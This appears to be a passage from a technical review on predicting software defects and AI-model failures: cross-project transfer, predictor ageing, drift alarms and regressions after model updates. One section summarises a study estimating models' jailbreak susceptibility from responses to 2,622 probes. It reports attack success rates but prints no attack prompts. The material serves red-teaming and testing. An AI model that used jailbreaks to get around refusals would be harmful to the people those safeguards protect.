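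Obvious similarities between projects were a poor guide to which predictors would transfer. Accuracy was higher when both projects came from the same domain, such as two browsers, but precision and recall didn't differ significantly. Recall was lower when the projects shared a programming language. Precision was higher when both projects used code review, and also when the training project supplied more data than the target. *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction* (Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna, 2017) reports that predictors in the experiment transferred better from open-source projects to closed-source ones than the reverse.

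### Choosing similar projects or pooling them all

One response to these results was to choose the training data more carefully. In 2009, Turhan and colleagues proposed keeping only the rows from other projects that most resemble the target's own files. Their method needs no labels from the target and was among the best of the 24 that Herbold and colleagues compared.

Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues compared selection with pooling in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, predicting which individual code changes cause defects in 11 open-source projects. They used only features available for a project without a history, which ruled out the experience of the developer who made the change. They scored the predictors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

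The predictors scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on their own projects and between 0.38 and 0.79 on one another's. Of the 110 cross-project pairs, 42 scored at least 0.70. The predictor trained on Bugzilla, a bug tracker, scored 0.38 on Maven, a build tool. That is worse than guessing, but Maven's predictor scored 0.66 on Bugzilla. A bad cut-off therefore can't fully explain one-way transfer, because in this case the ranking itself failed in one direction.

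None of these predictors would have passed the 2009 test, even on the project it was trained on. The Mozilla predictor had an AUROC of 0.80 on Mozilla, but its precision was 0.14 because only 5% of Mozilla's changes caused defects. A predictor's rank on its own project was almost uncorrelated with its typical rank on the others (0.036).

Kamei and colleagues then tried several ways to use the other ten projects. The table gives each method's AUROC as a share of the AUROC of the target project's own predictor.

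| Source of the borrowed prediction | Share of the target's own AUROC |
|---|---|
| One project, chosen for similar correlations among its features | 88% or more |
| One predictor trained on all ten projects | 85–96% |
| Average prediction of ten separate predictors | 85–99% |
| One predictor trained on all ten, with features converted to ranks | 56–84% |

These percentages make the borrowed predictors look better than they are, because guessing already scores 0.5. If the target's own predictor scores 0.78, a borrowed one that scores 90% as high gets 0.70. It beats guessing by 0.20 instead of 0.28, which is a margin more than a quarter smaller.

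Choosing a single similar project gave decent results, but they got worse when the comparison used more than four features. Pooling avoided that choice, and dropping the less similar projects from the pool or giving them less weight made no significant difference. With only 11 projects, a test can easily miss a real difference, but Kamei and colleagues' advice to use all the data rather than filter out projects that look different is sensible. The rank conversion was an attempt at a universal predictor, but ten projects were probably too few, since other researchers had built theirs from 1,398.

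Across the 30 studies Hosseini and colleagues reviewed, methods that select or transform the training data tended to raise recall and lower precision. They mention one industrial team that reported cutting inspection effort by 72% using data from very different fields, but they concluded that cross-project prediction needed more research before anyone could rely on it.

### When a trivial rule costs less

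Whether higher recall is worth lower precision depends on what a missed defect costs. *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 cross-project methods by cost on 67 software products. Averaged over three cost measures, none of them beat a trivial rule that treats every piece of code as defective.

The first measure charges one unit for each false alarm and 15 for each missed defect:

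$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 15 \times \text{missed defects}}{\text{number of items}}.$$

The trivial rule flags every item, so its only errors are false alarms. Its average penalty for errors was 0.53 on one collection of products and 0.72 on the other, compared with 3.84 and 2.48 for random labelling. Only one of the 26 methods ranked above it, and only on one collection.

If an item has a chance $p$ of being defective, flagging it carries an average penalty of $1-p$ and skipping it carries one of $15p$. Flagging therefore has the lower penalty whenever $p$ exceeds 1/16, or about 6%. In the two collections, 34% and 17% of items were defective, so skipping an item was better only when its chance of being defective was well below the average for its collection.

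For an AI model that seldom fails, the opposite rule is better at the same costs. Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe responses to 0.63% of the Broadwaters' prompts. Testing every prompt would cost 0.99 per prompt and testing none would cost 0.09, so testing nothing is the trivial rule a predictor has to beat. Testing everything has the lower cost only if a missed failure costs more than about 158 times as much as a wasted test, which may well be true for a severe harm.

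Herbold's second measure, which is closer to prioritised testing, is the share of defects an engineer finds by inspecting 20% of the code. Treating everything as defective gives every item the same score, and Herbold broke ties by putting the smallest items first. Inspecting items in this order found 34% of the defects in one collection and 32% in the other, a lift of 1.7 and 1.6. No method did significantly better. Nine did equally well, but their classifiers had put all or nearly all items in one class, so their order was also close to smallest-first.

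The trivial rule also tied for first place on the third measure, which adds up the defects found at every possible budget. Scores that ignore cost did not predict these results. Across the methods, the ranking by cost had a correlation of −0.047 with the ranking by AUROC and three similar measures.

AI models also cost more to run on some inputs than on others, so a tester with a fixed budget should compare the ranking from a predictor trained elsewhere with simply running the cheapest inputs first.

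### Pooling the records of several AI models

AI testers can compare failures across models more directly than software engineers can compare defects across projects. They can ask two language models the same questions and see whether both fail on the same ones. Software projects contain different files, so a defect in one has no direct counterpart in another.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one predictor on the pooled records of eight target language models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on graded answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with roughly 10,000 questions for each target. Each example contained the question, the target's name, its full response and a label for whether the response was correct. For comparison, they also trained separate predictors, each on the record of a single target.

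The researchers then tested the pooled predictor on two models and a set of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA, none of which it had been trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Test | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, trained for the test | Calibration error, pooled | Calibration error, trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model: Phi-3-mini | 0.876 | 0.853 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
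| New model: Qwen3-32B | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| New dataset: TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

On the new models, the pooled predictor did about as well as one trained on each model's own results. Phi-3-mini was the harder test because the training set included several Qwen models but no other Phi model. On the new dataset, TriviaQA, the pooled predictor's ranking was as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were off by about ten percentage points. Refitting the scores on 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the error to 3.1 percentage points.

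This predictor needs the target's response, so it saves only the work of grading. It also works partly as a grader. Showing the pooled predictor which option the target had chosen raised its accuracy by about seven points. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the target's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of the transfer therefore seems to come from Qwen3-8B's own knowledge of the exam's subjects, which doesn't help in deciding which prompts to run.

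Xiao and colleagues also trained predictors that see only the question, as an assessor does. Training these on eight models' records instead of one improved accuracy by two points, which suggests that models fail on some of the same questions. A question-only predictor built on Llama3-70B predicted Llama's successes with 77.6% accuracy, and one built on Qwen2.5-72B predicted them with 78.2%. An outside auditor could therefore build such a predictor on a different model from the one being audited without losing accuracy.

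### Locating a new model with a hundred runs

To rank prompts for a particular new model, a pooled predictor needs some information about that model. Developers seldom publish comparable details of their models' training or architecture, so Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, used behaviour instead. They ran each model on the same set of about 100 reference prompts and gave its passes and failures to the predictor as features. In the notation used above, the chance that version $v$ fails on prompt $x$ is

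$$\hat{P}_v(y=1\mid x) = h\big(y_v(r_1),\dots,y_v(r_{100}),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_{100}$ are the reference prompts, $f(x)$ describes the new prompt and $h$ is a classifier trained on the records of earlier models. The tester runs the new model on the reference prompts and can then score any other prompt without running it.

The test models made the experiment fairly demanding. On 22 reasoning datasets, the team trained on OpenAI's older and weaker models and tested on four versions of GPT-4. On a second collection, HELM-Lite, the team tested on eight models from Anthropic and Meta after training on models from other companies.

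When the new prompts came from the same mixture of tasks as the training prompts, the method did slightly worse than a predictor built for the new model alone. That predictor needed about 26,000 graded answers from the new model on the reasoning datasets and 3,000 on HELM-Lite. Scores stopped improving around 100 reference prompts, and choosing those prompts at random worked about as well as choosing them by clustering or factor analysis.

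The method was unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Pacchiardi and colleagues held back whole kinds of task, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, AUROC generally fell. On some of these tasks, even the predictor with the new model's full record did poorly. On others, the method was outperformed by one of two simple baselines, one using only pooled results from the earlier models and the other trained only on the new model's hundred results. On arithmetic, the version with randomly chosen reference prompts had an AUROC below 0.4.

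The method probably failed partly because it described prompts by text embeddings. These also failed on new benchmarks in *General Scales*, where rated demands worked better. A tester could combine rated demands with reference runs, but would have to check that the combination works.

Rare failures cause a different problem. If a model fails on 0.63% of prompts, it has a 53% chance of passing all 100 randomly chosen reference prompts. The predictor then receives 100 identical entries, so it can't distinguish this model from any other that rarely fails.

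### Predicting how easily a model gives way to attacks

Comparing the text of the responses avoids that difficulty, because two models that both refuse a request can still word their refusals differently. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (May 2026), Helm, Liu and Yang used this idea to estimate a model's attack success rate. They collected responses from 82 models to 2,622 probes, most of them jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and used the 79 models with complete responses for prediction.

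To place a new model among the others, the tester sends it $m$ of the probes and turns each response into an embedding. The distance between models $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_F,$$

where $\mu_i$ is a table with one row per probe, holding the average embedding of model $i$'s responses to it. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared differences. A standard method then converts the distances into positions on a map with eight dimensions. The predictor estimates the new model's attack success rate from its position and from the known rates of the models already on the map. Helm and colleagues got better results by averaging this estimate with the plain share of probes that succeeded. With one probe, the plain share received 17% of the weight on average, and with 50 probes it received 84%.

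The combined estimate picked out the most susceptible quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.84 using ten probes and 0.94 using fifty, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Harmless probes predicted a model's susceptibility about as well as probes from a typical harmful category, so a tester may not need to send dangerous requests to get a first estimate.

Simple alternatives also did well. Compared with counting successes, the combined estimate lowered the average error in the attack success rate by 5.2 percentage points with five probes, 2.4 with ten and only 0.3 with fifty. With ten or more probes, a basic statistical model that gives each AI model one level of susceptibility and each probe one level of difficulty did better than the map alone. A combination of all three did best or nearly best at every number of probes.

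The map is therefore useful mainly to a tester who can afford very few runs. Few testers are that constrained when the prompts are short chats. The related experiments on defences made about 1.5 million calls for about $1,000, and at that price running all 2,622 probes costs less than two dollars per model. The savings would be larger for long agent tasks, but Helm and colleagues did not test the method on those.

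The output is also a rate for a whole model, so a company can use it to choose which of its 79 models to examine first, but not to rank the prompts for any of them. The main judge counted any reply of at least ten characters without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a harmless change of subject would count. A second judge, a language model, produced rates that correlated with the main judge's at 0.86.

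The random split of models limits the result more seriously. The team divided the 79 models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. The training set could therefore include a target's close relatives and models newer than the target, whereas someone testing a new release has only older models to learn from. The population included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind current models, and the random splits don't test whether a map built from that generation can place models from the next. Zimmermann and colleagues had avoided the timing problem in 2009 by excluding pairs in which the training data came from a later date than the target.

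Helm and colleagues repeated the work on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, even though the model's weights stayed the same. A predictor built for a model under one system prompt may therefore work poorly for the same model under another. Fifty probes again identified the most susceptible quarter of the system prompts fairly well, with a score of 0.86.

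### Checking a borrowed predictor before using it

A team about to deploy a new model, with graded records from a dozen others, can start with a predictor trained on all of them, as the results on pooled software projects suggest. If it has to favour some records, it should favour those from models that behave like the new one. In the defence experiments by Helm and colleagues, a refusal example chosen for the behaviourally closest model cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for another model from the same company. With the language model as judge, the gap was under one point.

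To find out which models behave alike, the team needs a shared probe set, meaning a set of prompts that the new model and all the older ones have answered. About a hundred random prompts are a reasonable start if failures are common. If failures are rare, the set should include known attacks or other hard prompts. It should also include requests from the new model's expected users, because transfer has been weakest on unfamiliar tasks.

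The team should then test the borrowed ranking on fresh prompts, for example by running the 100 top-ranked prompts and 100 random ones. With a base rate of 2% and a lift of 4, it would expect about eight failures in the first group and two in the second. A worthless ranking would put at least eight of those ten failures in the first group about one time in twenty, so a smaller lift takes more runs to confirm. When some prompts cost much more to run than others, the team should also spend the same amount on the cheapest prompts and check whether the ranking finds more failures. If the predictor estimates a failure rate, its estimate should be more accurate than both the rate counted directly from the probes and the average rate for the same company's models.

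If the ranking does better in these comparisons, it is worth using on prompts like the ones in the test. Its probabilities still need refitting on the new model's results before the team uses them to forecast how many failures remain. If the ranking does not do better, the team can still use the test results as the first training data for a predictor of the new model's failures, and it can keep sampling at random until it has enough failures to train on.

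## How software defect predictors age and when to retrain them

A predictor trained on a project's own records avoids the problems of borrowing one from another project, but the project keeps changing after training ends. Developers join and leave, rewrites move the bug-prone code, and habits that used to cause bugs die out. Ekanayake, Tappolet and colleagues (2009) applied the term concept drift to this in *Tracking concept drift of software projects using defect prediction quality*, and they usually trace it to a change in the process that produces bugs. Software projects keep years of dated records, so researchers can measure how fast they drift.

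### Stable and unstable periods

In *Time variance and defect prediction in software projects*, Ekanayake, Tappolet and colleagues (2011) studied more than six years of history from the open-source projects Eclipse, Netbeans, Mozilla and Open Office. For each month, they used a decision tree to predict which files would have a bug reported. Its inputs included how often developers had edited each file and how many bugs they had recently fixed in it. Roughly one file in twenty was defective.

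They trained trees on histories of every possible length. For Eclipse, the trees that predicted April 2005 had an AUC of around 0.9, while those that predicted August 2003 had an AUC of only about 0.6. The best training history for a given month was usually between the shortest and longest available.

To find out how long old data stays useful, the team then trained each tree on just two months of history and moved those two months further back from the target month. They counted an AUC of 0.65 as decent. That threshold is modest, but an established method called BugCache reached only 0.66 to 0.76 in its best months on Eclipse, depending on its settings, and its median was barely better than guessing. The team called a period stable if more than 80% of the predictions within it had an AUC above 0.65.

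Prediction quality for Eclipse was stable from April 2002 to July 2003, when even data more than a year old gave decent predictions. It then dropped, and partly recovered in 2004. For Mozilla, it was stable from May 2001 to November 2004, long enough for training data more than three years old to give an AUC of around 0.7. Retraining once a year would have been too slow for Eclipse in the summer of 2003 and would have gained little on Mozilla in 2002.

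Ekanayake and colleagues ran a separate linear regression for each project to find which changes in project activity accompanied the drops in AUC. AUC fell when more authors were editing the code than in the training months. In Eclipse, ten additional authors were associated with a 0.065 drop in AUC. In the other three projects the effect was about a tenth as large, and in Open Office it was not statistically significant. AUC also tended to fall when bug fixes made up a larger share of the edited lines, except in Netbeans. The researchers suggest that newcomers bring new programming habits, which lead to new kinds of bugs, but they say they have no evidence for this.

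Neither sign is a reliable warning by itself. The number of Eclipse authors dipped three times in the first seven months of 2003, but only the third dip came just before the predictions got worse.

The team therefore combined the signs in a second model, which forecasts the defect predictor's AUC from the project's recent activity. Its forecasts were off by 0.04 to 0.07 on average, and their correlation with the actual AUC was 0.55 to 0.65. A manager would use the defect predictor only when the forecast is above some cut-off.

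The predictors that passed had an average AUC of at least 0.65 in three of the four projects, with cut-offs of 0.825 for Eclipse, 0.8 for Mozilla and 0.6 for Open Office. For Netbeans, a cut-off of 0.7 gave an average of only 0.61 to 0.62. Because the right cut-off differs between projects, a team would need a lot of its own history to find it. The averages also become unreliable at high cut-offs, where few predictors remain.

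An AI developer could try the same thing with records of its past updates, and learn which kinds of update tend to make a ranking unreliable. It would need records of many updates, though, since even four software projects required different rules.

### What a year costs in Qt and OpenStack

*Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (McIntosh and Kamei, 2018) measured ageing in just-in-time predictors, which score individual code changes. It used 37,524 changes from Qt, a user-interface toolkit, and OpenStack, a cloud-computing system. Both projects evolved rapidly during the study period, 2011 to 2014.

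The researchers cut each history into three-month periods and, in a second analysis, six-month periods. They trained short-period predictors on a single period, and long-period predictors on that period and everything before it. They then used each predictor to score the changes in every later period.

They measured the ranking by AUC and the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a defective change and 0 for a clean one:

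$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A predictor that answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

McIntosh and Kamei found that both scores were considerably worse one year after training. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) report in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* that AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.34 after a year for the short-period predictors on OpenStack. Long-period predictors did not keep their power any longer than short-period ones.

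The weight of each group of features also changed over time. The size of a change was usually the most important feature for predicting defects, but its weight in one period consistently overstated or understated its weight in later ones. This can mislead a team that uses the predictor to explain its defects. If one quarter's predictor attributes most of the risk to inexperienced authors, the team may set up a mentoring programme just as another cause becomes the main one.

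McIntosh and Kamei therefore recommend that teams retrain on data from the last three months to keep the predictions accurate. For planning quality improvements, they recommend using at least six months of data, because feature weights learned from a longer span depend less on the peculiarities of one period.

### Cleaner labels and a fairer comparison

Rodríguez-Pérez and her co-authors repeated the OpenStack half of this work with better labels. Most studies find defective changes with an algorithm called SZZ, which takes a bug fix, finds the last change to the same lines, and labels that change as the one that introduced the bug. But some bugs were not introduced by any change to the code. For example, correct code can stop working when an outside library starts to behave differently, and SZZ then labels a harmless change as defective.

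Two raters read the 1,880 reports behind the OpenStack data and found that 11.3% described bugs with an outside cause and another 29.1% did not describe bugs at all. When Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues removed the labels from bugs with an outside cause, AUC on later periods rose by up to 16 points, and the loss after a year narrowed to between 8 and 19 points. Feature weights still changed from period to period. The reports that weren't bugs had a smaller effect, lowering performance by up to 4 points. The replication confirmed that predictors lose accuracy within a year, but suggested that bad labels had made the loss look more erratic than it was.

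Even the narrower range overstates ageing, because it starts from each predictor's score on its own training data, where any predictor scores well. Five of the short-period predictors were old enough to be tested a year after training. They had lost 14 points on average by then, 10 of them in the first quarter.

Comparing old and new predictors on the same test quarter is a fairer way to measure the benefit of retraining. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues report scores for the cleaned data that allow this comparison for five quarters. The table gives the AUC.

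| Test quarter | Trained on the quarter a year earlier | Trained on the previous quarter | Trained on all earlier quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sixth | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Seventh | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Eighth | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Ninth | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Retraining on the previous quarter raised AUC by 6 and 11 points in the first two rows and by only 2 in each of the others, which brought the average from 0.67 to 0.72. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts with 200 failures, and with the same bell-curve assumption, a tester with 1,000 runs would find about 62 failures instead of 50. That improvement is worth having if retraining takes little work, but the tester would still miss most of the failures.

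The predictors' probabilities aged worse than their rankings. The predictor trained on the second quarter had a Brier score of 0.15 in the third quarter and 0.34 in the ninth, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Its AUC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.66 to 0.60 over the same period. Part of the rise in Brier score probably comes from a growing share of defective changes, since freshly trained predictors also had worse Brier scores in later quarters. The decline in the probabilities matters mainly to a team that forecasts the number of remaining bugs.

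### Four projects where predictors hardly aged

In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?* (2021), Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues reproduced the original result on the original Qt and OpenStack data. They then ran a similar analysis, using six-month periods, on more than 218,000 changes from Mozilla, the PostgreSQL database and two parts of Eclipse. On this second set of data, the predictors did not clearly get worse with age.

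Jahanshahi and colleagues had replaced the original logistic regression with a random forest, so they repeated the test with logistic regression and got the same result. Differences between the projects are a likelier explanation for the different findings. The researchers note that the four new projects were not evolving as rapidly as Qt and OpenStack. The features also differed, since the new data did not include how reviewers had handled each change.

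The two results may also be more similar than they sound. In the seventh half-year of Eclipse JDT, the project's tools for Java programmers, a predictor trained on the second half-year scored 0.69, and one trained on the sixth, two years later, scored 0.73. This is a single comparison, but the gap of 0.04 is similar to the average gap in the cleaned OpenStack data. Although Jahanshahi and colleagues found no consistent decline, they also say that the best scores usually came from fairly recent training data.

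They do agree fully with the original study that the weights of the features kept shifting. A predictor can evidently rely on different features from one period to the next without its ranking getting noticeably better or worse.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Researchers can only see a predictor age if they keep their data in date order, and many don't. If they shuffle the rows before splitting them into training and test sets, a predictor may learn from a 2010 release and "predict" the bugs of a 2009 one. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019) call this time travel in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*. With one release from each of 2008, 2009 and 2010, there are six ways to train on one and test on another, and three of them train on the later release.

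One of their examples is the 11-project study by Kamei and colleagues, whose pooling results appear above. Unlike in the 622-pair experiment, Kamei and colleagues paired projects without considering dates, so some of their scores depend on information no team would have had at the time.

Bangash and colleagues re-tested five cross-project methods on releases of 14 open-source projects from 1999 to 2009, grouped by half-year. They picked a date, trained on releases before it, skipped one half-year and tested on later releases. Then they moved the date and repeated the test. The skipped half-year gives developers time to find and fix bugs in the training releases, so that the labels don't depend on events in the test period.

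They did this in four versions, because the training data and the test data can each cover either a fixed length of time or everything available. Training on all past releases and testing on the next group suits a team about to ship, while training on a fixed recent period suits a researcher who wants to compare methods fairly across dates. They trained about 90,000 models in total.

The same method could look good or bad depending on the date. Four of the five methods had an average F1 score of around 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09. A researcher who tested one of them once could easily have reported 0.29 or 0.45. AUC varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.046. Much of the instability therefore probably comes from the base rate, the share of classes (the units that make up a Java program) that are defective, which strongly affects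 F1 but hardly affects AUC. In these data it ranged from 4% in one release of Camel to 99% in one release of Xalan.

The ranking of methods also changed. Of the five methods, the one ranked lowest in the benchmark by Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski had the highest average AUC here, about 0.64, while the two ranked highest scored about 0.56. The benchmark covered more datasets, so date order may not be the reason for the difference. But the method that scored best here was also the steadiest, and it uses no defect labels, so less of what it has learned goes out of date when the causes of defects change.

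Bangash and colleagues advise researchers to limit each claim to the period they tested. Someone testing AI models can follow this advice by training a predictor on the results of versions one to three, testing it on version four, and repeating this over several updates. A single score from shuffled results is weak evidence of how well the predictor will work on the next version.

### Waiting for a change to count as clean

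The half-year gap represents a delay that every software team faces. A change is labeled "defective" when someone fixes a bug and traces it back to that change. No similar event shows that a change is clean, so the team has to wait for some time $w$ and then assume that a change without a known bug is clean.

Some of those assumptions are wrong. If a share $b$ of all changes are defective and a fraction $S(w)$ of the defects are still hidden after the wait, then the share of "clean" labels that are false is

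$$\frac{b\,S(w)}{1-b+b\,S(w)}.$$

In Eclipse JDT, 14% of changes were defective. If half of the defects were still hidden after three months, 7.5% of the changes marked clean at that point would be defective. Waiting until only a tenth were hidden would reduce this to 1.6%, but the training data would be older. Some defects take more than eleven years to surface, so no practical wait would eliminate these mislabeled changes.

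The delay makes it harder to follow the advice to train on the last three months. Researchers who analyse a finished history can label changes using bugs that surfaced long after the training period. A team retraining today has only the bugs that have surfaced so far, so its gains will probably be smaller than those in the OpenStack table.

If reviewers inspect every change that the predictor flags, they learn within days whether it is defective, while a bug in an unflagged change goes unnoticed until a user runs into it. The newest labels then come mostly from the kinds of change that the old predictor rated as risky.

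AI testers still have to wait for failures that only users report, and their newest labels are just as lopsided if they run only the top-ranked tests.

### Recent data, all data or other projects' data

A team retraining a predictor has to choose how far back its training data should go. On their four additional projects, Jahanshahi and colleagues compared predictors trained on the latest six months of data with predictors trained on all data up to that point.

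| Project | AUC, latest six months | AUC, all data | Brier, latest six months | Brier, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse JDT | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Mozilla | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Eclipse Platform | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| PostgreSQL | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Training on all the data, rather than only recent data, raised AUC by one or two points in all four projects. It improved the Brier score in two of them and worsened it in the other two, so its benefit is mainly in ranking. On the Qt and OpenStack data, recent data did better in the same test. In the cleaned OpenStack data above, the two choices never differed by more than two points. How far back the training data goes therefore seems to matter less than whether it includes the latest period.

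A compromise is to keep old data but use less of it the older it is. When training on $i$ periods, Jahanshahi and colleagues drew a random share $k/i$ of the changes from period $k$. With five periods, they used all of the latest one, 80% of the one before, and so on down to 20% of the first. This gave better Brier scores than either alternative, but the differences in AUC were too small to show which method was best. They recommend this method, although it needs constant retraining.

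Data from other projects can help when a project has little recent data of its own. In *Cross-Project Online Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Tabassum, Minku and Feng continually updated their predictors with new changes from both the target project and others. They found that combining the data helped at the start of a project and reduced sudden drops in accuracy later. This may be because another project had already been through whatever was new to the target project. An AI developer could similarly keep other models' graded results in the training set even after its own model has a long record.

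Frequent retraining also takes computing time. *IRJIT* (2022) shows why retraining is needed, using a predictor that learned from the first 10% of a project's history and then declined notably. It instead proposes a search-based method that looks up past changes resembling the new one, so updating the system is quick and only requires adding the latest changes to the index. However, an old example whose label no longer fits stays in the index until someone removes it.

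Whatever data the team chooses, it should check the predictor's probabilities separately from its ranking. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) tested newer neural predictors on Qt and OpenStack data. The average gap between predicted and actual defect rates was 33–35 percentage points for DeepJIT and 8–12 for CodeBERT4JIT. The study did not follow predictors over time, so these gaps don't measure ageing. But a team can't assume that a new predictor's probabilities start out accurate and only watch for them to get worse. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that adjusts the confidence of every prediction by a single factor, worked better on some predictors than on others.

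### Drift alarms with and without labels

Instead of retraining on a schedule, a team can wait for evidence that the predictor has got worse. A common drift alarm tracks the error rate as labels come in. After $t$ labelled changes, the error rate $p_t$ has a standard error of

$$s_t=\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{t}}.$$

The alarm remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when the sum $p_t+s_t$ was lowest, and it goes off when

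$$p_t+s_t \ge p_{\min}+3\,s_{\min}.$$

If the lowest error rate so far was 10%, reached after 1,000 changes, $s_{\min}$ is a little under 1%, and the alarm sounds once $p_t+s_t$ reaches about 12.8%.

When defects are rare, the error rate, like accuracy, is a poor measure of how good the ranking is. The team should track recall at budget or AUC instead, although these need more labels because their estimates depend on a small number of defects.

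Label delay hurts this kind of alarm more than it hurts scheduled retraining. If labels take three months to settle, the alarm reflects the predictor's performance three months ago. A team that retrains every quarter would already have replaced that predictor.

Alarms that need no labels react at once. They compare the features of recent inputs with those of the training data, or the predictor's recent scores with its earlier ones, and go off when the difference is larger than chance would explain. Either comparison can detect input shift, but both can miss concept drift. Suppose 20% of a project's large changes and 5% of its small ones cause defects, and the team then adds a second reviewer for large changes, which cuts their defect rate to 2%. Developers keep submitting the same mix of large and small changes, and the distributions of features and scores stay the same. The predictor still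 ranks large changes as riskier than small ones, although they are now safer.

More elaborate statistics have the same limitation. Chitsazian and colleagues look for drift in the explanations of the predictor's scores, meaning how much each feature contributed to them. But if the predictor hasn't changed, the explanations, like the scores, depend only on the inputs. They can therefore show that developers are submitting a different kind of change, which often accompanies drift, but not that the same kind of change has become safer.

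Such alarms can also be false. If a project takes on a lot of documentation work, the mix of changes may look very different while the old ranking remains good. A team could instead retrain the model and check whether the feature weights have changed, but this would also have raised false alarms on the four projects that Jahanshahi and colleagues studied, where the weights changed but the ranking did not get clearly worse.

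An AI update is an extreme case of the second-reviewer example. It does not change the prompts, so an alarm that monitors them will not go off, however much the failures have changed.

### Choosing a retraining interval

Retraining every three months is a sensible starting point for a project that changes as fast as Qt or OpenStack did. A slower project can retrain every six months or once a year and lose little. After each retraining, the team should test the old and new predictors on the latest labelled period and switch only if the new one ranks defects better. A record of these comparisons shows how fast predictors age in that project. If the new predictor is better by two points or less several times in a row, the team can lengthen the interval. A sudden large improvement is a reason to shorten it.

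For AI models, retraining a failure predictor on a fixed schedule suits changes in what users and attackers send, and researchers have tried retraining detectors of jailbreak prompts as often as weekly. A fixed schedule suits changes in the target model less well, because the model's weights stay the same between releases and can then change completely overnight. Depending on when the last release was, the predictor's labels may still be current after three months or out of date within a week.

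## Choosing what to retest after a model update

When a new version of a model comes out, a tester usually has graded results for the old version and none for the new one. Rerunning every test is often simplest if it takes little time and money. Otherwise, the tester has to decide which tests to run first. The old version's failures are an obvious place to start, but the new version may also fail on inputs the old one handled correctly.

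### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of the old version's successes that become failures:

$$\text{NFR} = \Pr\left[y_{\text{new}}(x)=1 \mid y_{\text{old}}(x)=0\right].$$

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured this rate for updates to small open models. The table shows the results on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions when Qwen3 8B replaced Qwen2.5 7B. Some counts were calculated from a rounded accuracy gain, so they may be off by one or two.

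| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Old version wrong | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The new version fixed 428 old failures and broke 365 old successes, so accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.6%. The average reflects only the net gain of 63 questions, while the negative flip rate is 29%. The update from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 had a more extreme result on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved.

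A tester who reran only Qwen2.5's failures would find 1,327 of Qwen3's 1,692 failures, or 78%. That share can be much lower when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 10,000 prompts, and an update repairs half of them but breaks 1% of the 9,800 successes. The new version has 100 remaining failures and 98 new ones. Rerunning the original 200 failures is an efficient first step, since half of them still fail, but it misses the 98 new failures scattered among the 9,800 prompts that the old version passed.

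Some apparent flips are due to chance. If a prompt fails 10% of the time on both versions, a single run of each will show a negative flip 9% of the time. Guessing on multiple-choice questions has the same effect. Sheng and Lu had each model pick the most probable token at every step, which makes the labels repeatable but covers only one response per question. They cite Cacioli's argument that repeated sampling measures such changes more reliably.

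### Predicting flips from the old version's confidence

Sheng and Lu asked whether a tester could predict which problems solved by the old model the new one would fail. They studied five updates within model families, all between models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a separate, sixth case because the new model was much stronger. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs).

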